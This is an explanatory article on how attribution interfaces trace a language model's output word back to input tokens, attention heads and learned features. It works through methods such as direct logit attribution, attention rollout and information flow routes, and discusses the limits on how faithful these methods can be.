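# Tracing a language model's words to its attention heads and features: what attribution interfaces can and cannot show users

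## What these interfaces show and how to judge them

An attribution interface is a program that lets a person select a word in a language model's output and see which input words and which components inside the model contributed to it. A language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers have built such interfaces since the late 2010s, at first for other researchers and more recently for students and the general public.

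Suppose someone types "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the model continues with "Paris". When they click "Paris", the interface colours the words of the prompt, "Eiffel" and "Tower" strongly and the rest faintly. Clicking "Tower" lists attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another, with head 7 of layer 21 at the top. Clicking that head lists features, which are recognisable patterns in the model's internal numbers, with labels such as "landmarks in Paris" and "French cities". The head number and labels are made up, and few tools offer the whole sequence, but each step exists in some tool. To read any of these screens correctly, users need to know how the model got from the prompt to the word.

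### From the prompt to "Paris"

The model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum"; other models split the word differently. A word the user clicks may therefore contain several tokens, in which case the tool has to add up their scores or pick one.

Each token starts out as a long list of numbers. Every layer of the model then adds something to the list at every position, and researchers call this running list the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the sum is simple:

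*final state at a position = the token's starting numbers + everything the attention heads added + everything the feed-forward layers added*

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this view central because it lets an analyst split a result into the parts that produced it.

Heads move information between positions, while a feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's list of numbers into a much longer list, applies a simple function to each entry (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result back to the original length. Much of the model's factual recall seems to happen in these layers. So in the example, feed-forward layers probably add something about Paris at the position of "Tower", and heads then carry it to the end of the sentence. When Lincroft and colleagues translated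 one model's layer-20 state at "Tower" back into tokens, "France" came first and "Paris" third. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a state can hold information that later layers never use.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by a large table to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 9 for "Paris", 7 for "France" and 6 for "the", their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The program then either takes the most probable token or samples one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

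The model scored "Paris" before the word was in the text, so the numbers shown when a user clicks "Paris" come from the position of "in", the last token before it. These numbers relate to the word's score, not to the random draw that selected it. If sampling had produced "France", an interface could show what gave "France" its logit of 7, but nothing inside the model would explain why a token with an 11% probability was chosen. This is a good reason to list the alternatives next to any attribution, as *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for models that write code, does for each token a user selects.

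A click also covers only one run of the model. Barez and colleagues write that most current methods for tracing a computation deal with a single token, and that the computation behind behaviour that spans many tokens is still hard to identify and summarise. Someone who wants to know why a model wrote a bad paragraph has, in effect, a hundred or more separate explanations to read.

### Attention heads: where to read and what to copy

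A head performs two operations, and many attention displays show only one of them.

The query-key part, or QK, determines which positions the head reads from. The head computes two short lists of numbers, a query and a key, from the residual stream at each position. It calculates the attention score from "in" to "Tower" by multiplying the query at "in" by the key at "Tower" entry by entry, adding the products and dividing by the square root of the lists' length. Softmax then turns the scores for all available positions into attention weights, which sum to 1. In a model that generates text, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

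The output-value part, or OV, determines what the head copies. It turns the state at each position into a vector, which the head scales by the attention weight and adds to the residual stream. With a weight of 0.7 on "Tower", the head adds 0.7 times the OV vector for "Tower" to the state at "in". If that vector is close to zero or unrelated to cities, the attention shown by the thick line between "in" and "Tower" contributes almost nothing to the prediction of "Paris". *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts a map of contributions beside the usual map of attention weights.

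Induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text, show this division clearly. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) shows one in a small open model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, on a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". When the name recurs, QK finds the previous occurrence of the current token and selects the token that followed it. OV copies that token towards the output, and the model spells the name as before.

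A line on the screen that ends at "Tower" does not necessarily mean that the word "Tower" mattered. Earlier heads may already have copied information about "Eiffel" to that position, and a later head reads whatever has accumulated there.

### Features, and why single neurons are hard to read

An attention head copies a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and a user needs some way to put that list into words. The obvious unit is the neuron, one entry in the long middle list of a feed-forward layer, but only some neurons respond to a single concept. Many respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, which researchers call polysemanticity.

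The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, is superposition, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In a layer with two neurons and three concepts, each concept can have its own direction, spaced evenly around a circle, but at least one neuron must respond to more than one concept. A real model has thousands of dimensions and perhaps millions of concepts, whose directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose without any shortage of dimensions.

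In most interfaces, a feature is one of these directions. To find features, researchers train a second network, most commonly a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the model's internal states using only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a direction is most active and labels that direction.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that people put too much weight on the result. Training rewards directions that reproduce the model's states accurately, whether or not people can read them. The usual test of a label measures how well it predicts when a direction is active, so a label can pass even if it describes something that merely tends to occur at the same time, rather than what the direction does. For example, a direction labelled "French cities" might really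 respond to travel writing, and the test would not reveal this. This is a problem for interfaces aimed at lay users, because the label is the part they can read most easily and probably the part least closely tied to the model.

### The levels of a layered display

A layered display takes the reader from words to components, adding detail at each level. Each level suits a different question, and much confusion comes from mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another.

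| Level | What appears on the screen | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Input words | Colour or scores over the prompt | Which tokens influenced this word? |
| Heads | A ranked list of heads, with lines between tokens | By what route did information reach the output? |
| Features | Labelled directions active at a position | What did that information consist of? |
| Graph | Arrows from tokens through features to the output | How did the pieces combine into this word? |

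The toolkit Inseq gives a good picture of how the influence of input words shifts as a sentence grows. In *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) prompted a model with "To innovate one should", and it continued with "think outside the box". The word "innovate" mainly influenced the start of the idiom, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.5. After that, the influence moved to the words of the idiom itself, and the probability rose to 0.99.

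Users can also use the same toolkit to examine why the model produced one word rather than another. For "Can you stop the dog from", comparing "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog". Both words fit the grammar, so the comparison cancels the grammatical influences and leaves those related to meaning. Without a stated alternative, the colours combine both kinds of influence.

Different methods of scoring words can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and Inseq alone offers eleven methods. Looking at the deeper levels only partly fixes this problem. Colouring words by score also assumes that parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify in much work of this kind. The assumption fails for "Eiffel" and "Tower", because either word alone would point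 to Paris much less reliably than the pair.

Models have too many attention heads for a usable display to show them all. BERT-Large, a model from 2018, produces 384 attention patterns for every input. Features are even more numerous, so a graph has to be pruned heavily to be readable. When it works, a graph can show an intermediate step that colouring the prompt would not reveal. In the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Texas" feature becomes active on the way to the answer, "Austin".

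### From attention viewers to combined displays

The early tools showed attention because it was the easiest thing to draw. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, which built on an earlier viewer by Llion Jones. It offered lines between tokens for a chosen head, thumbnails of every head at once, and a close view of individual query and key entries. All three views concern queries and keys. Vig listed value vectors among the things still to add, and warned in the introduction that attention's usefulness for explaining individual predictions "may be limited". A successor, exBERT, added statistics on a model's internal representations. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes both tools and repeats the warning, because different sets of attention weights can yield similar outputs. *AttentionViz* (2023) scaled the idea up into an "attention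 atlas", still based on queries and keys.

Other developers started from the feed-forward layers. *LM-Debugger* (2022) translated the updates those layers make into tokens and let users alter the updates to shift the prediction. The LM Transparency Tool (2024) covered both attention and feed-forward layers, and let users click from a chosen prediction down to single heads and neurons. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) added a flow diagram of the influences behind each generated token, for users with no programming skills.

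Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added features to this kind of tracing. In March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced words back through features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also used features to explain why heads attend where they do. In May 2026, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interface that shows heads and features in one display. The website Neuronpedia adopted the interface within weeks.

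All of these tools are for researchers, or at least practitioners. Tools for the public grew out of teaching. Cho and colleagues (2026) report that *Transformer Explainer*, a browser lesson built around a small live model, has drawn more than 490,000 users. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens because, they argue, lessons of this kind explain what a model consists of but not how it arrived at a given word. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) uses a second language model to explain the heatmap in prose, which is easier to read but adds another step at which an error can enter.

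### Who can look inside which model

Showing nearly anything beyond the input words requires access to the model's internal numbers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, this mainly takes computing power. The LM Transparency Tool supported GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 at release, and its developers tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters. PatchLens avoids the hardware problem by sending the work to a shared research facility. Lin and Chanin count more than 36,000 heads from 37 models on Neuronpedia. The site shows its *Attention Visualizer* and features on the same page for a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. Showing features requires more than the weights, because somebody must first train the second network for each model.

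Users of a closed commercial model see only its text and whatever else the company chooses to publish. Barez and colleagues note that access to internal states is "often unavailable in black-box deployments", and for ordinary subscribers it is almost always unavailable. Anthropic has released more than most companies, including the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a short tour of its findings for general readers, and the HeadVis demonstration. The public demonstration covers every head in Google's open Gemma 3 1B, but only a subset of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with feature-level breakdowns for a few examples. Its code is open, although Anthropic does not maintain it. None of these releases lets customers click on a word in their own conversations with Claude and see where it came from.

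Users who cannot inspect a closed model have partial workarounds. Some word-level methods delete or replace parts of the prompt and measure how the output changes, which in principle needs no internal access. Users can also run the same prompt through an open model and inspect that one, but the explanation then describes the open model, and the closed one may work differently.

### Faithful, plausible, useful for prediction

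Even with full access, users must decide whether to believe the display. Researchers use three standards, and a display can meet one but fail another.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished the two clearly in 2020 and complained that many authors conflate them. Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, the person sees an input with an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

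An interface that coloured every noun would give a plausible result on the Eiffel Tower prompt, highlighting only "Eiffel" and "Tower". But the result would be wholly unfaithful, because the colours would be the same for any model, including one that had learned nothing. Some widely used techniques for highlighting parts of an image have come close to this, producing similar pictures whether or not the model had learned anything.

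An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would misrepresent how the model reached its answers. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Unfaithfulness is a problem when the reasons themselves matter. In their example, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation to be the model's actual reasons.

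An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict the model. A printout of every multiplication behind the output "Paris" would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them anticipate the model's behavior.

Researchers disagree about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions a view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language model as the judge. This would follow if two models that always give the same answers had to reach them in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind many tests. The assumption is hard to defend for language models, because one model may use a robust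 method and another a brittle shortcut, and nobody could tell them apart on ordinary inputs. The rule "it names the city where the landmark stands" would predict both models equally well without describing how either works internally. Successful prediction is therefore weak support at best for a display that makes claims about particular heads and features.

Faithfulness is hard to measure directly. Asking people, even experts, whether a display makes sense measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because they don't already know how the model works and so can't check the display against it. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, since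 an explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

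## What can be calculated from a single run of the model

Many of the numbers on an attribution screen come from arithmetic that anyone can check, although no single test settles whether an explanation is faithful. A program runs the model once, saves its internal states and calculates how much each part added to the score of the selected word. These amounts are harder to interpret than to calculate, because the calculation treats as constant some parts of the model that would change if the text changed.

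### Direct logit attribution

Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed list of numbers in the model's output table, its output direction. To score "Paris", the model multiplies the final state at "in" by the output direction of "Paris", entry by entry, and adds the products. The final state is itself a sum of what the components wrote, and multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding. The logit therefore splits into one term per component:

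*logit of "Paris" = (starting numbers · P) + (output of each attention head · P, added up) + (output of each feed-forward layer · P, added up)*

P is the output direction of "Paris", and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results. If head 7 of layer 21 in the Eiffel Tower example has a term of 2.1, that head supplied 2.1 of the 9 points that "Paris" scored. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equation.

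In many models, the rescaling step before the output table subtracts the average of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by learned constants. The standard deviation depends on all components together, so strictly the logit doesn't split into a separate term for each one. Tools therefore take the standard deviation from the actual run and treat it as fixed. The terms then add up exactly to the logit for that run, apart from any constant offsets in the model, but they don't predict what would happen if a component were removed. Suppose a head contributes 10, which is divided by 5 to give a term of 2. Without the head, the standard deviation might fall to 4, and every other term would grow by a quarter.

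The method also leaves out indirect effects, which is a bigger omission. It counts only what a component writes into the state at "in". The feed-forward layers at "Tower" may well have recalled the fact about Paris, but they get no term because an attention head carried their output to "in", and the method attributes the whole contribution to that head.

### Inside one attention head

A head's output is also a sum, made up of OV vectors scaled by attention weights. Its term in the logit therefore splits again, into one contribution per position: the attention weight times the push that the OV vector gives the target logit. Here is a made-up head that reads three tokens:

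| Token | Attention weight | Push per unit of weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.57 |

Token A gets 70% of the attention but supplies about 12% of the total. Token B supplies 105%, which is possible because token C subtracts 18%. A designer who wants shares below 100% can divide the size of each contribution by the sum of all three sizes, ignoring signs, which gives 9%, 78% and 13%, but the display then has to mark C as counting against the word.

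Even from these contributions, a user can't tell what the head would do without a token. If the user hides token A, softmax spreads its weight over the other two in proportion to their existing weights, giving B 0.67 and C 0.33. The head's total for the word then rises from 0.57 to 1.67, almost three times as much, even though A's contribution was positive. The calculation also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to A.

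In BERT, a token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* by running 992 Wikipedia passages through the model, multiplying each attention weight by the vector it applied to, and measuring the length of the result. Earlier researchers had found heavy attention to punctuation and to the special token that separates passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same heavy weights, but the vectors for these tokens were so short that little information came from them. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits the idea that a head with nothing useful to copy directs its attention to a token that contributes nothing.

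They also tried the method on a German-to-English translation model, pairing each English word with the German word that scored highest. Scoring by vector length instead of attention weight cut the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. The error rate is based on reference word pairs, but a model could in principle translate a word without relying on the word it is paired with.

A vector's length doesn't show whether the vector pushes toward "Paris", pushes against it, or has no bearing on it. A display of lengths would therefore hide the fact that C, in the table above, counts against the word. Value-weighted attention of this kind is a good correction to an attention map, but it measures how much the head copied from each position, not whether that helped the word.

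Models that generate text also direct attention to positions that contribute little, usually the first one. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, compared two ways of dividing credit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. When they divided a head's credit by attention weight alone, and a feed-forward layer's by neuron activation, the opening marker was the most important input on 32% of prompts from a task with short sentences and on 4% of ordinary texts. When they counted what each position or neuron added to the head's or layer's output, the marker was never the most important input.

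### Following information through the layers

Both calculations so far cover only one step. A user who wants to know about the words of the prompt has to trace back from the last layer to the first, because by the later layers the state at "Tower" contains much more than that word.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers. Because the residual stream carries each state forward unchanged, rollout first averages each layer's attention pattern with one in which every position attends only to itself. In a two-layer example, "in" puts 0.8 of its second-layer attention on "Tower" and 0.2 on itself. In the first layer, "Tower" puts 0.6 on "Eiffel" and 0.4 on itself, while "in" attends only to itself. After averaging, "in" draws 0.4 from "Tower" and 0.6 from itself in the second layer,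 and "Tower" draws 0.3 from "Eiffel" and 0.7 from itself in the first. Multiplying along each path gives "Tower" 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, "in" 0.60, and "Eiffel" 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, even though "in" does not attend to "Eiffel" in the second layer.

To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with attention weights and 0.71 with rollout scores. A related method that treats weights as the capacities of pipes scored 0.70, but it becomes very slow on long texts and few people use it. On a sentiment model, both methods did little better than attention weights. That test compared the scores with the model's sensitivity to small changes in each word, and none of the three methods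 correlated above 0.14 in the last layer.

Rollout has the same faults as the attention weights it multiplies. It ignores the OV vectors, so token A in the worked example would keep its 70%. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, doesn't distinguish positive from negative contributions, and assumes, with no basis in the model, that attention and the unchanged state contribute equally. Abnar and Zuidema developed it on models that read a sentence in both directions. They warned that in models that generate text, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the scores will favour the first few tokens unless the user corrects for it. Without that correction, the colours on a chatbot's prompt would partly show which words came first.

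*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) replaces attention weights with a measure of how much each vector contributes to the sum it is part of. The method starts at the final state and lists every vector the model added to form it, including one for each combination of head and source position. It scores these vectors, keeps those above a threshold and repeats the procedure from the states they came from. The result is a graph of the main routes from the prompt to the output.

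To see how the score is calculated, suppose the vectors (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1) add up to (4, 1). The size of the sum, measured by adding the absolute values of its entries, is 5. Measured the same way, the three vectors lie at distances of 2, 4 and 6 from the sum. Subtracting each distance from 5 leaves 3, 1 and −1. The method then sets negative values to zero and divides each value by the total. The first vector gets 75%, the second 25% and the third 0%, even though the third lowered the sum's second entry from 2 to 1.

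The LM Transparency Tool draws these routes. Users can move the threshold to see more or less of the graph, and click a line to see the head most responsible for it. Tufanov and colleagues also list the neurons that contributed most at a step, whereas earlier tools listed the most active ones. Because of how contributions are calculated, the graph tends to leave out components that oppose the result, like the third vector. The calculation also starts from the whole final state instead of one token's logit, so the graph is the same whichever word the user asks about, and someone who wonders why "France" came close sees the routes for "Paris".

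### Reading unfinished states as words

The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate state to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. This works because the intermediate state is a list of numbers of the same length as the final state. Direct logit attribution gives each component's contribution to a token's score, while the logit lens gives the total up to that point. The contributions add up exactly to that total only if both methods use the same rescaling. In the LM Transparency Tool, each circle on the graph opens a list of the top tokens at that point. The tool can also apply the output step to what a single head or neuron added to the state, which shows the tokens that component promotes and suppresses.

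The logit lens works only if the middle layers use the same directions as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls it unreliable because it gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and because a model may represent the same thing differently from layer to layer. In the paper's example, GPT-Neo 2.7B yielded nothing readable before layer 21. The paper proposes training a small translator for each layer instead. This gives clearer readings but puts another trained component between the user and the model.

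The model may therefore have made progress by layer 10 even if the reading there is nonsensical. A sensible reading shows the model's state at that layer, but not which component or input word produced it. Some of the information that heads pass to one another also doesn't correspond to any word.

### A task with a known circuit

To check these methods, researchers need a case in which they already know roughly what the heads do. The usual one is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small sentences like "Mary and John were at the office, and John handed a letter to", which should end with "Mary". They then replaced internal states along one route at a time with states from a sentence about three unrelated people, and watched how the scores changed. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads. Its core works in three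 steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") act at the final "to". They pick up this record and change the queries of the heads in the next step, which steers those heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", now attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

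Other heads do the opposite of the name movers and lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because a less confident guess incurs a smaller loss when it is wrong.

The circuit is well supported but incomplete. On its own, it reproduces 87% of the model's average preference for "Mary" over "John". But Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal reduces the circuit's performance far more than the whole model's, partly because backup heads take over when others are removed. The circuit still helped them predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

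Direct logit attribution can find the name movers and the heads that counteract them, because both write to the final state. It would largely miss the S-inhibition heads, which act by changing where other heads attend. The logit lens is unlikely to help either, because the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", and a position has no entry in the vocabulary.

Information flow routes do better. Ferrando and Voita used them to recover most of the known heads in 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated version of the replacement method. They also found several heads that are active on nearly every prompt. Subtracting the routes for sentences with three different names removed these heads, but this requires the kind of matched prompt the method was meant to avoid. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both approaches to study multilingual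 models, describes the same trade-off. Information flow routes don't need paired prompts, but they produce larger circuits with more generic components.

### UNPACK: passing credit backwards

Chen and colleagues designed their method, UNPACK, to include the indirect effects. It starts with direct logit attribution and passes each component's credit back to its inputs. For an attention head, it first divides the credit among the positions the head read, according to what each one contributed. It then splits each position's share into three equal parts, for the earlier components that shaped the query, the key and the value. For a feed-forward layer, it divides the credit among neurons and then among the components that activated them. The procedure repeats until all the credit has reached the input words. The user gets a signed score for each word and a list of the named paths that the credit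 followed.

UNPACK addresses why a head attended where it did, a question the other methods leave out. Chen and colleagues used it to trace the queries of the name movers on 100 indirect object prompts. The S-inhibition heads appeared every time and typically ranked first among the attention heads above the first layer. In traces of the keys, they appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. With UNPACK, Chen and colleagues found the same connection in the queries that Wang and colleagues had located earlier, but without intervening on the model. They also correctly traced the values of the S-inhibition heads to the duplicate-token heads.

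These rankings leave out the heads in the first layer, which get a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats. When the sentence had no repeated name, one duplicate-token head in a later layer fell from 4.4% of the credit to 0.2%, while a first-layer head that isn't part of the circuit kept about 14% in both cases. Chen and colleagues compare such heads to a constant that the model always adds. The heads' contribution is large and real, but it doesn't explain why the answer is "Mary". A user looking at one prompt can't tell these heads from the ones that matter for the task. Telling them apart requires a second, matched prompt, and many questions have no obvious match.

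Some of the numbers also depend on conventions. Splitting a head's credit into thirds always gives two thirds to where the head attended and one third to what it copied, whatever the prompt. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, dividing by their small total produces shares far more extreme than the 105% in the worked example. UNPACK limits this by setting a minimum size for the divisor. With this minimum, its word scores passed a standard test on all sentences, compared with 53%, which is close to chance, without it.

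That test removes input words in order of importance and checks whether the probability of the predicted word falls faster when the most important words go first than when they go last. On 300 sentences, the average gap between the two orders was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for information flow routes and about zero for a random order. Both methods therefore find words that affect the prediction. But information flow routes did almost as well as UNPACK even though they give the same scores for every possible output word, so passing this test is weak evidence that a display explains why the model preferred one particular word.

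In the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues measured how much a name in the second clause supports a prediction of the same name. When the name hadn't occurred before, it supplied 23.9% of the positive credit, which suggests simple copying. An unrelated name got 8.7% from the same position. When the name was a repeat, like the second "John", it supplied 7.3%, as if suppression had cancelled all the copying. Flow routes gave 7.2% for both the name itself and the unrelated name, so they showed no copying to suppress.

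UNPACK's scores for connections between components also predicted which connections would do the most damage if cut. Within a layer, the average rank correlations between score and damage were 0.72 to 0.96 in five models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the scores are a useful guide to which connections to examine, but Chen and colleagues say that contribution "complements intervention rather than replacing it".

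### Why Paris, and rather than what?

Every attribution is calculated for a chosen target, and a different target can reverse the ranking of heads. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Paris" and 1.9 to that of "Rome", as a head that raises the logits of city names in general might do. A second head adds 0.8 to "Paris" and subtracts 0.4 from "Rome". For the question "why Paris?", the target is the "Paris" logit, and the first head leads by 2.0 to 0.8. For the question "why Paris rather than Rome?", the target is the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit, and the second head leads by 1.2 to 0.1. Both rankings are correct, so if an interface doesn't state its target, users have to guess which question the ranking applies to.

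A token's raw logit can be a misleading target for attribution, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A component that raises every token's logit by 5 would contribute a large term but have no effect on the output. GPT-2's raw logits lie around −100. When Chen and colleagues used them as the target for AttnLRP, a method that passes a fixed total of credit backwards, the heatmap came out inverted and passed the removal test on only 6% of sentences. It passed on 99% once they subtracted the average logit of the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the average in effect changes the question from "why Paris?" to "why Paris rather than an average token?"

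The same issue arises with comparison prompts. In one standard task, GPT-2 has to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The original researchers compared these with sentences in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were involved in both, which makes sense, since the model still has to choose a number above 01. When they used years ending in 00 instead, the heads that seem to compare numbers became less important.

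The score is also separate from the random draw that follows it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the correct name outscored the other name in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, which may be lower because the correct name had to outscore every other token. A program that samples from these probabilities would write something other than the correct name about half the time, and no attribution could explain why the draw picked that token.

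Each further token needs a new calculation. Ferrando and colleagues write the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A 200-token reply from GPT-2 small has 200 targets and, with 144 heads, 28,800 head terms, even before splitting them by position. Scores can be added up over the whole reply, but the total is hard to interpret because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The attribution for word 150 may point mainly to word 149. To get back to the prompt, the user then has to request an attribution for word 149, which may have been chosen partly by random sampling.

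### Why a correct sum need not predict behaviour

Many users look at highlighted words to find out what would happen if the words changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can't guarantee an answer. The theorems are about attributions to a model's inputs (which they call "features", though these have nothing to do with features inside a language model). They cover every method with two properties:

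- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as a blank input.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function stood alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of including an input over many combinations of the other inputs. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input.

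A correct attribution does not necessarily show whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. For example, two models each take a single input with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A outputs whatever number it receives. Model B's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at an input of 0.5, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value, so any complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both. But raising the input to 1.1 raises model A's output to 1.1 and lowers model B's to 0.8.

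The general proof works the same way. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the model could be any member of a family whose models can vary freely outside that neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, the family then contains a model that has both, so a user who sees only the attribution can't rule out any such behaviour. Any rule that uses the attribution to tell two behaviours apart does no better in the worst case than guessing. For example, if a rule recognises models with one behaviour at least 80% of the time, it must mistake some model with the other behaviour for one of them at least 80% of the time.

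Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can also fail outside the worst case. For models drawn at random from a very simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

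None of these experiments used a language model, and the theorems don't apply directly to the logit sums described above, which divide a score among components and have no baseline. In principle, the theorems apply to prompt colourings made with Integrated Gradients, if the inputs are the lists of numbers that stand for the words. The lesson also applies by analogy to head-level displays. In the worked example, token A had a positive contribution, but hiding it increased the head's total contribution.

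Retraining raises a related problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof requires only that equally good models can differ in which input matters more. "Eiffel" and "Tower" nearly always occur together, so two equally good language models might well rank them in opposite orders, and a ranking faithful to one model would then be wrong about the other.

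Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then testing it by running the model again. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with more than 90% reliability, whether a model is sensitive to a small change in any of ten inputs, provided its output can't change too abruptly. A user who wants to know what "Eiffel" does in the Eiffel Tower prompt needs far fewer runs. They can replace it with "Tokyo" and see whether the model still answers "Paris".

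## Tracing a word back through learned features

Replacing "Eiffel" with "Tokyo" shows whether the word matters, but not what the model did with it. A sum over heads and layers doesn't show this either. A term of 2.1 for one head measures how much that head contributed to "Paris", but not what it copied. An attribution graph is meant to show the steps in between. It is a diagram for a single prompt, with tokens, labelled features and candidate outputs as nodes. A program calculates the strengths of the arrows that connect them.

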